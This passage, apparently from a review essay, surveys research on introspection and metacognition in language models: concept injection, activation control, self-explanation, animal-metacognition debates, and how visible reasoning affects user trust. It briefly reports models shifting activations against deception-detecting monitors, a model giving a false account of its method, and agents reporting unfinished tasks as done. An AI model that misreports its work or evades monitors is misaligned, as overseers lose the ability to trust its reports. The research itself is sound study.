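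This is better evidence of control than the earlier significant results, because a general reaction to high or low scores should mostly cancel out over 42 different measures. But the effect is tiny. The 1.8 points are the difference between trying to raise the score and trying to lower it, so the average shift in each direction was only about 0.9. Nobody knows yet how the models produce this effect. In similar tests with safety monitors, which are probes trained to detect things such as deception, the effects were small and rare.

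### Injecting a concept

In neurofeedback, the model has to find the right change to its activations itself. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey (2026) instead changed the activations directly and asked the model whether it noticed. Lindsey used activation steering, with which Kumaran and colleagues had made a model abstain more or less often. To obtain a vector for a concept such as constellations, Lindsey recorded the activations after the request "Tell me about constellations" and subtracted the average activations for the same request with other words in place of "constellations". Lindsey then added this vector to the model's activations at one layer, at various strengths.

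Before each trial, researchers told the model that they might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. In one trial with the vector for constellations, Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it detected a thought, and mentioned Orion and the Big Dipper.

A model could also notice, just by reading its own output, that it has started to write about an odd subject. When Lindsey injected the concept "amphitheaters" at a late layer, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence, and then changed its answer. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, identified the concept correctly, and wrote coherently.

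| Models | Successful detection | False alarms without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | About 20% | 0 in 100 trials |
| Seven other released Claude models | Lower | 0 in 100 trials |
| Versions trained to avoid refusing requests | Varied | Sometimes frequent |
| Models before training as assistants | No more frequent than false alarms | Fairly frequent |

The 20% figure is for the layer and strength that worked best. The model often failed to detect weaker injections, and with stronger ones the concept sometimes dominated its response. After an injection of "dust", for example, the response described seeing a speck of dust.

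Lindsey ruled out several simple explanations. The vectors did not make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions. The model also still succeeded in 18% of trials when the prompt let it talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so it did not need to claim it had detected a thought as an excuse to talk about the concept.

Another experiment tested whether models use their earlier activations without being asked to introspect. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 which word came to mind while it read a sentence, but replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked about it, the model usually said the answer had been an accident. If Lindsey had injected the concept of bread while the model was reading the sentence, the model was more likely to accept the answer as its own and make up a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the answer did not have this effect.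 The model therefore seems to check an answer partly against its earlier activations.

### Something unusual, or something injected?

Lindsey's design meets the requirement of privileged access because the prompt is the same with and without an injection, so researchers who read only the prompt could not tell the trials apart. It is still unclear what the model detects.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) broadly replicated the result with a Qwen and a Llama model. Neither model gave a false alarm in the trials without an injection (30 and 50 respectively). The effect also held up against control questions, such as whether someone had injected a thought into another model. But the models often detected an injection and then named the wrong concept, and apples were a common guess. Lindsey found something similar in Opus 4.1, which sometimes detected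 random vectors (in nine of 100 trials at a high strength) and then named words with no recognisable pattern.

A model could therefore be responding to an unusual state without information about its cause. Singh and colleagues tested this by adding trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept, but they left its activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's result, often called these trials injections. When the researchers added "manipulation of the text" as a possible answer, the models still failed to distinguish the two kinds of trial. Llama was close to chance and favoured "injection", while Qwen favoured "no intervention".

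This is a good reason not to say that the models recognise an injection. It is weaker evidence against self-monitoring, because the instruction to be obsessed also changes the activations. A person might notice that she can't stop thinking about apples without knowing whether an advertisement or a brain stimulator was the cause. Singh and colleagues accept that monitoring a state and knowing its origin are different abilities.

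Their second condition for introspection is that the model must represent something about its own state. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became unusually large would detect many injections, but few people would say it introspects. Lindsey also requires such a representation and acknowledges that the experiments provide only indirect evidence for it.

Other experiments show that models can report more than the presence of something unusual. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text and asked the model which one. Three small models did better than the 10% expected from guessing, even when the position labels were in random order. They did poorly when the researchers wrote the concept's name at that position instead of injecting it,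 so the models were not simply looking for a word that stood out.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested whether a model can detect an injection that has already ended. They injected a concept vector into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, then removed the vector before asking the model about the injection. The injection could still affect the model, because the model stores some results of its computations on earlier tokens and uses them to process later ones.

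At first, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added a document that explained how models might access earlier activations and included the summary of Lindsey's study, and the injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. Provisional predictions from late layers favoured "yes" much more strongly, but the last two or three layers suppressed it. A model's written answer can therefore understate the information in its activations.

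The document probably did not help by teaching the model a method. When the researchers asked more vaguely whether a concept seemed salient, meaningless filler text of the same length gave the highest accuracy, 84% (chance is 50%). In Llama-3.3-70B, the document reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%.

Injection also shifted the probability of "yes" by up to 26 percentage points on questions unrelated to introspection that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. In several conditions, this shift was larger than the shift on the question about injection. Answers to easy factual questions barely changed. Part of the effect may therefore be a change in how the model answers when it is unsure.

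That would not explain how the model could identify the concept. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the model a list of nine concepts and read its choice from a layer near the end. With the best prompt, it chose correctly in 99.9% of trials for programming and 89% for death, but never for cats or bread. The injected concept had influenced the stored results in a specific way, and the model could use this influence to answer a question. Whether that is introspection depends on whether it meets Singh and colleagues' second condition, which Pearson-Vogel and colleagues do not claim.

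### Thinking about aquariums

Lindsey also tested whether models can change their activations on request. He asked the model to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In other trials, he told it not to think about the word. He then measured how closely the activations on the copied sentence matched the word's vector.

In every Claude model, the match was closer when the model was told to think about the word than when it was told not to. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums had a similar effect. Sentences that only mentioned aquariums, positively or negatively, had much less effect or none. In Opus 4.1, the trace of the word disappeared by the last layer, so it did not affect the text, but in older models some of it remained.

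Telling a model not to think about a concept usually left a trace of it in its activations, much as people find it hard not to think of a white bear. Baldelli and colleagues cite a broader 2026 study by Kowalski and colleagues in which the instruction worked better, leaving the concept no easier to detect than if the prompt had never mentioned it.

These experiments do not require privileged access, because the prompt names the concept and anyone who reads it knows how the activations should change. The model may be preparing to write about aquariums, as it would for an ordinary request, and then not doing so. Still, an instruction can change a model's activations without changing its visible output. The fixed-sentence experiments show that models are much worse at finding the right change from a score alone.

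### Changing a belief without changing the text

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) combined the labels used in neurofeedback with an injection. They asked questions such as "What is the capital of France?" after a false claim that the capital is New York. They use "belief" to mean a representation of a possible answer, here Paris or New York, whether or not the model treats it as true.

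To measure how dominant a belief is, they copied the activations from one position and layer into a separate prompt that made the model describe them in words. They then checked whether the description mentioned New York:

dominance = (positions and layers with a mention) / (all positions and layers)

If 30 of 200 descriptions mention New York, its dominance is 0.15. The researchers divided these values into low, medium and high, showed each model 30 labelled questions, and asked it to label others. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B were right 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. When the two models' dominance values differed, each predicted its own better than the other's.

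Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier given only the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome", could do as well as the model or better. For Gemma, the classifier was right about the true answer's dominance 57% of the time, compared with 48% for the model. Some names may be dominant because they are common, which would make the labels predictable without access to activations.

The injection result is harder to explain this way. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues added activations representing the false answer while the model read the question, but did not change the text. Gemma's share of "high" ratings for the false answer rose from 17% to 47%, and its share of "low" ratings fell from 54% to 20%. Injecting an unrelated belief had little effect.

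Gemma's ratings therefore depended on its activations as well as on the text, but this is true of everything a model does, including classifying a film review. Singh and colleagues suggest that the model may estimate the rating from the names, and that the injection disturbs this estimate by making one name more prominent. The experiment does not distinguish this from a second process that monitors the belief. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues agree that distinguishing the two would require analyzing the mechanism.

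Baldelli and colleagues list several other cases in which an apparent ability disappeared once researchers added proper controls. One comes from *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026), which studies whether models have privileged knowledge of the correctness of their own answers.

### Explaining an addition

Noticing an injected concept is much simpler than describing a computation. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. As Li and colleagues recount, the model used many mechanisms at once, including one that responds to sums near 92, and reached the correct answer. But when the researchers asked how it had done this, the model described a method it had not used, the one children learn at school of adding the units, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

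The model seems to have learned how to add separately from how to explain addition. Its training data contain many explanations of carrying, but probably none that describe a mechanism for sums near 92. A written trace can likewise present steps that contributed little to the answer.

In the same study, the model also explained one calculation accurately. To calculate 5 × √0.64 and round the result down, it computed intermediate results internally, and it later reported the steps correctly. These are also the standard textbook steps (the root is 0.8, and five times 0.8 is 4), so a model that only repeated textbook methods would have given the same explanation. The correct report is therefore no better evidence of privileged access than the wrong one. A better test would be to change the method the model uses internally, as Lindsey changed the concepts, and see whether its explanation changes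 too.

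## When mental words help and when they mislead

Researchers can borrow a word, an instrument or an explanation from psychology, and each needs different evidence. For example, "thinking" is a borrowed word when it labels the text a model writes before its answer. Whether the label misleads readers depends on what it makes them expect, which has to be tested in experiments on readers.

Meta-d', a measure borrowed from psychology, works only where its assumptions hold. The ratio of meta-d' to d' suited Servajean and Servajean's two-choice tasks but not Cacioli's open-ended questions. Neither result depends on whether a model has anything like a feeling of confidence.

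An explanation is the hardest of these to justify. Suppose someone claims that a model wrote a long trace because it was deliberating over a hard problem. The fact that people also take longer over hard problems doesn't show that the model works the same way. In Dujmović's example, a bird and a car both take longer to travel a longer distance, but they move differently. To support the explanation, researchers have to change the suspected cause and rule out simpler ones, for example by altering a step in the trace and checking whether the answer changes.

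Evidence that a measure borrowed from psychology works on language models can easily be mistaken for evidence that the psychological explanation applies to them too. For example, GPT-5's ratio on sentiment judgments would be 0.86 whether the model inspected its answer or produced both the answer and the rating from the same evidence.

### Morgan's Canon and the animals that skipped tests

Psychologists who study animals have argued about such explanations for more than a century. In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed that we should not credit an animal with a higher mental ability if a lower one explains its behaviour, a rule now known as Morgan's Canon. Morgan's dog Tony could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched him find the trick by accident and gradually perfect it, but a visitor who saw only the result might have thought that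 Tony understood latches.

The debate over animal metacognition is a modern example. In a common experiment, a monkey sees a box of dots and reports whether it is sparse or dense. A right answer earns food, a wrong answer leads to a tedious wait, and a third response skips the trial. Like people, monkeys mostly skip the boxes near the boundary between sparse and dense. *Uncertainty Monitoring and Metacognition by Animals*, which reviews such studies of monkeys, dolphins and people, counts these results among the strongest similarities between human and animal performance. J. David Smith and his colleagues concluded that some animals monitor their own uncertainty.

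Sceptics suggested that the animals had merely learned associations. A monkey might avoid medium-density boxes because they had often led to a wait, or skip because skipping had itself brought rewards. In *Monitoring without metacognition*, Carruthers (2004) proposed another explanation, in which the animals really do think, but only about the world. Philosophers call this first-order thinking, and they call thinking about one's own thoughts second-order.

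Suppose a correct answer earns the monkey food worth 1 point, a wrong answer brings a wait worth −2, and skipping is worth 0. If the monkey is 90% sure that the box is dense, answering "dense" is worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 on average, so it should answer. If it is only 55% sure, answering is worth 0.55 − 0.90 = −0.35, so it should skip. This calculation requires a degree of belief about the box, but no belief about the monkey's own mind. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, explain skipping as this kind of risk estimate. They attribute animals' searches for missing information to a kind of curiosity about their surroundings.

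People in these experiments often say that they skipped a trial because they felt uncertain. Carruthers suggests that they are interpreting their choice when they say this, and that the feeling of uncertainty did not cause it.

Smith and his colleagues replied to the associative explanation with new controls. They stopped rewarding the skip response, and animals still used it sensibly. They also held back rewards and penalties until the end of a block of trials and gave them out of order, so a monkey could not learn which boxes led to a wait. Robert Hampton's 2001 experiment removed the visible cue. His monkeys saw an image and, after a delay, chose whether to take a memory test before the test images appeared. They did better on the tests they chose than on those they had to take. These controls made simple association a much less plausible explanation.

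The controls do not refute Carruthers, because he had not relied on association. He proposed a gatekeeping mechanism to explain some of the further findings, which holds an animal back when two competing plans are about equally strong. Defenders of animal metacognition replied that a mechanism is itself metacognitive if it assesses whether first-order thinking will produce a correct response. By this point the two sides disagreed more about what to call the animals' behavior than about the behavior itself. Proust (2019) traces part of the trouble to the word "metacognition", because its Greek prefix suggests a thought about a thought. Metacognition in that sense requires concepts such as knowledge and belief, but an animal could respond to its own uncertainty without them.

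The same disagreement arises over models that decline to answer. One view is that confidence is a by-product of producing an answer. This is a first-order explanation like Carruthers's, and a model that skips the questions it would probably get wrong does not refute it. Researchers who study models can at least intervene directly, as Kumaran and colleagues did by steering activations.

Morgan's Canon is harder to apply to models than to animals because it requires ranking abilities from lower to higher. For a monkey, learning by association seems lower than reflection. But a model trained on human text can write "I'm not sure" by imitation, which may be simpler for it than tracking rewards. A better version for models would be to prefer the explanation that requires the fewest mechanisms nobody has demonstrated.

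### When human standards hide an ability

Too much caution can also lead to mistakes. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) argues that researchers readily question a model's success but too often take its failures at face value. The paper distinguishes performance, how well a system does on a test, from competence, its capacity to do well under ideal conditions. A student's test score, for example, can overstate their competence if they cheat or understate it if they are nervous.

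A model can fail a test because the test demands more than the ability it is meant to measure. To find out whether a model is sensitive to grammar, a researcher can ask it which is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or compare the probabilities it gives to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gives better results, because asking also requires the model to make an explicit judgment about language. In another case, models given a few examples in the prompt did as well as people or better at understanding deeply nested sentences. The models had seemed worse than people when only the people received instructions, practice and feedback.

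Too little computation can also hide an ability. Huginn, an experimental model, repeats an internal computation a variable number of times before it writes a word. One test sentence described someone who needed larger jars for their glow sticks because the blank "were too big". Huginn favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for ignoring factors other than a lack of ability that can make a model fail. People could use such factors to excuse any failure, so each proposed factor needs its own test. For example, Lawsen suggested that models failed the Tower of Hanoi puzzle because the answers were long, but when researchers tested this, length did not fully explain the failures.

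A second mistake, which they call mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss an ability because the model's method differs from a person's. A network with a general but unfamiliar method can add, whereas a program that only looks up memorised sums cannot, because it fails on new ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku's unusual way of adding 36 and 59 therefore does not count against its ability to add. The method may not be general, however. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes research in which models did arithmetic with many small rules, each for a narrow pattern of numbers. Haiku also gave a false account of its method, which counts against its ability to report how it works.

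Millière and Rathkopf accept people as a starting point for deciding what to look for in language models. They reject making every feature of human cognition a requirement, although one could object that human cognition is the only proper standard, since people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learn from human text.

Their argument suits addition better than metacognition. Someone who reliably gets new sums right can add, however they do it. But metacognition is partly defined by where the information comes from, so asking about the mechanism is not a bias in this case. For example, someone who declines chemistry questions because they know they are weak in chemistry is not monitoring their current thinking.

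Researchers also sometimes compare models with an idealized picture of people, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls anthropofabulation. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of expecting near-perfect grammar from a model while treating people's slips as irrelevant to their competence. People's introspection is also easy to overrate. In experiments by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in the 1970s, people confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.

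### Defining a mental word by its role

If researchers define a mental word functionally, by what a state does, they can use it without claiming that a model has experiences. Li and colleagues describe "functional metacognitive states" as internal variables that encode things such as a model's capability or the risk of a mistake and that influence its reasoning. A probe can test whether a variable encodes this information, and activation steering can test whether it influences the model's reasoning.

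Not all of Li and colleagues' results meet their definition of a metacognitive state. One of their six states, "audience expertise", comes from instructions to explain something to a PhD researcher or to a five-year-old. A probe told these instructions apart 99% of the time in a 30-billion-parameter model, but steering along the probe's direction hardly changed the output. Li and colleagues call such a state "read-only" and still count it as metacognitive, although it lacks the influence their definition requires and concerns the reader rather than the model.

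Another state, "self-assessed capability", comes from telling the model either that it is a mathematical expert or that it is a small model that often makes mistakes. The model can represent what these prompts say without assessing itself. Steering in this direction raised a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on word problems from 25% to 44%, so the direction may well affect the model's work. But it could do so by making the model write more like an expert, which would be a narrower role than the name suggests.

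A functional definition of metacognition can also be too broad. It has to require that a system monitor how it is handling a task. Otherwise it would include a thermostat, which monitors the temperature of a room and uses the result to control the heating. It would also include a laptop that slows down when its processor overheats, which monitors itself but not a cognitive process.

Even a good functional definition leaves open whether the system experiences anything. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that a system could have metacognition in this sense without being conscious, and that most animals do poorly on tests of metacognition but plausibly feel pleasure and pain. According to higher-order theories, however, a perception becomes conscious when a metacognitive mechanism monitors it, so evidence of monitoring could bear on whether a system is conscious. Biological naturalists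 such as Anil Seth, who tie consciousness to the regulation of a living body, would give the same evidence little weight.

### Many abilities under one name

Researchers use "metacognition" so loosely that Liu and colleagues, in their July 2026 survey, include every use they found, from calibration to self-correction and introspection. The results differ greatly from one use to another:

| What researchers tested | What they found |
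|---|---|
| Whether confidence matches accuracy | Mostly overconfident, but underconfident on a coaching task |
| Whether confidence separates right from wrong predictions about American football games | Some models did better than people, in small samples |
| Whether a model can predict what it will remember later | GPT models largely failed |
| Whether a model can explain how it weighed the factors in a decision | GPT-5 did about as well as people, unlike GPT-4o |
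| Whether reflecting on its work improves a model's reasoning | It often helped |
| Whether a model can detect a concept injected into its activations | Sometimes, but unreliably |
| Whether a model can divide limited effort among several problems | Models did this poorly |

A paper that reports better "metacognition" could be about any of these, and some of them may not involve monitoring. For example, an instruction to reflect could raise a score only because the model writes more before it answers. Related terms are also unclear. One group uses "metacognitive confidence" for a model's internal belief that it knows something, even if that belief is false, and another uses "metacognitive reasoning" for assessing whether a model knows something.

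Mental terms can also influence what researchers build. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of articles and found that anthropomorphic terms are common in language model research and becoming more so. They accept that these terms are often useful, but argue that the terms carry assumptions that limit research, such as the idea that models must reason in natural language. The language model Huginn is a counterexample, because it improves its answers by repeating internal computations without generating extra text.

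In the October 2026 textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, Max van Duijn and his co-authors ask of each finding what the model monitors, how researchers know, and whether the model uses the result to control what it does next. They do not try to settle the definition.

Findings that share a name can have different answers to these questions. In one experiment that the book describes, a model trained to predict its own behaviour in imagined situations did so better than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. This comparison with an outside observer suggests that the first model tracks its own tendencies, but it does not address control. Kumaran's steering experiments are evidence of control, but the model seems to have monitored its readiness to commit to an answer more than the answer's chance of being right. For the effort probe of Li and colleagues, even the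 answer to the first question is unclear, since the probe may have detected only the wording of the instructions.

Van Duijn and his co-authors conclude that the evidence is weaker for control than for monitoring. This matters most for agents, models that carry out tasks with many steps. Some agents have reported a task as finished when the state of the computer showed otherwise. Engineers can add a separate program that checks the result and sends the agent back to work. The monitoring and control then belong to the whole system, so a researcher could learn little from them about the model alone.

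### What visible "thinking" does to users

Critics of mental words, including Kambhampati and colleagues, worry that these words make people trust models too much. To test this directly, researchers could show two groups the same traces containing errors, under the heading "thinking" for one group and a neutral heading for the other, and count how many errors each group found. Nobody seems to have run this experiment. Existing studies vary either the language that describes AI or the text that users see, so the evidence about the word "thinking" itself is thin.

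Human-like descriptions seem to make little difference to whether people trust a product. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) had 954 people choose between pairs of invented products, such as two tutoring apps. The researchers randomly picked one product in each pair to describe in human-like language and avoided such language for the other. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the product with the human-like description. The partial exception was in the first of the two studies, where people chose a product for their own use about 57% of the time when its description suggested that it could know or decide things.

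Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had people in the United States read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other mentioned only "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, the 718 readers of these texts answered questions about topics such as who is responsible for harm and whether AI will replace doctors. The results favoured no difference between the versions on 12 of 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other.

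Another 97 people in this study read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and became more negative about its effect on society and less confident in safety testing. Because reading could change opinions, the lack of a difference between the two main versions is informative, although a single session cannot show the effect of years of such language. The study also did not test whether readers could spot a model's mistakes.

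Visible reasoning has clearer effects. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) gave 234 people a chatbot that advised them on a habit and on a difficult feeling. Some first saw a five-second "thinking" panel that displayed a promise to rely on evidence and expert knowledge. Those who saw the panel rated the chatbot's understanding and trustworthiness at 71.6 out of 100, compared with 61.7 among those who saw no panel. Ratings of competence did not differ reliably. The same prompt produced the advice in every condition, so the panel did not improve the advice.

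Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether seeing an AI's reasoning makes people neglect their own knowledge. In their preregistered experiment, 752 people predicted which job candidates a company would hire, saw an AI's recommendation, and could then change their prediction. In the second half, participants also knew how well each candidate's personality fitted the job, and the researchers told them that the AI did not. Participants agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with long reasoning.

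The group without reasoning also saw a moving symbol and the words "AI is thinking", so the extra agreement came from the reasoning text, not the word "thinking". Knowing about personality raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without visible reasoning and by 15.0 points with the long version. Part of this gap may be because visible reasoning had already modestly improved accuracy when people and the AI had the same information.

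More agreement is harmful only if people accept wrong answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with difficult science and mathematics problems that most participants could not solve. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek's R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. There were 25 people in each group:

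| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. People who saw a trace accepted more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones. They still accepted over half of the wrong answers, so traces were a poor safeguard. People accepted wrong answers least often when they were shown both sides, but with about 100 judgments of wrong answers per group, a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance.

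People may also miss errors in the reasoning itself. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one piece of AI reasoning about a moral situation described by a picture and a short text. Some of the reasoning had a planted error, and the researchers asked directly whether it contained one. People noticed 69.0% of contradictions and 66.3% of invented details, but only 39.4% of cases where an important step was missing. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound examples.

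Words such as "definitely" and "obvious" made people less likely to report an error. The estimated effect would lower a detection rate of 50% to about 38%. The confident wording did not measurably change how much people agreed with the AI or said they trusted it, so a survey of trust alone would have missed its effect. Because every participant saw some reasoning, the experiment cannot establish whether people would have judged the answers better without it.
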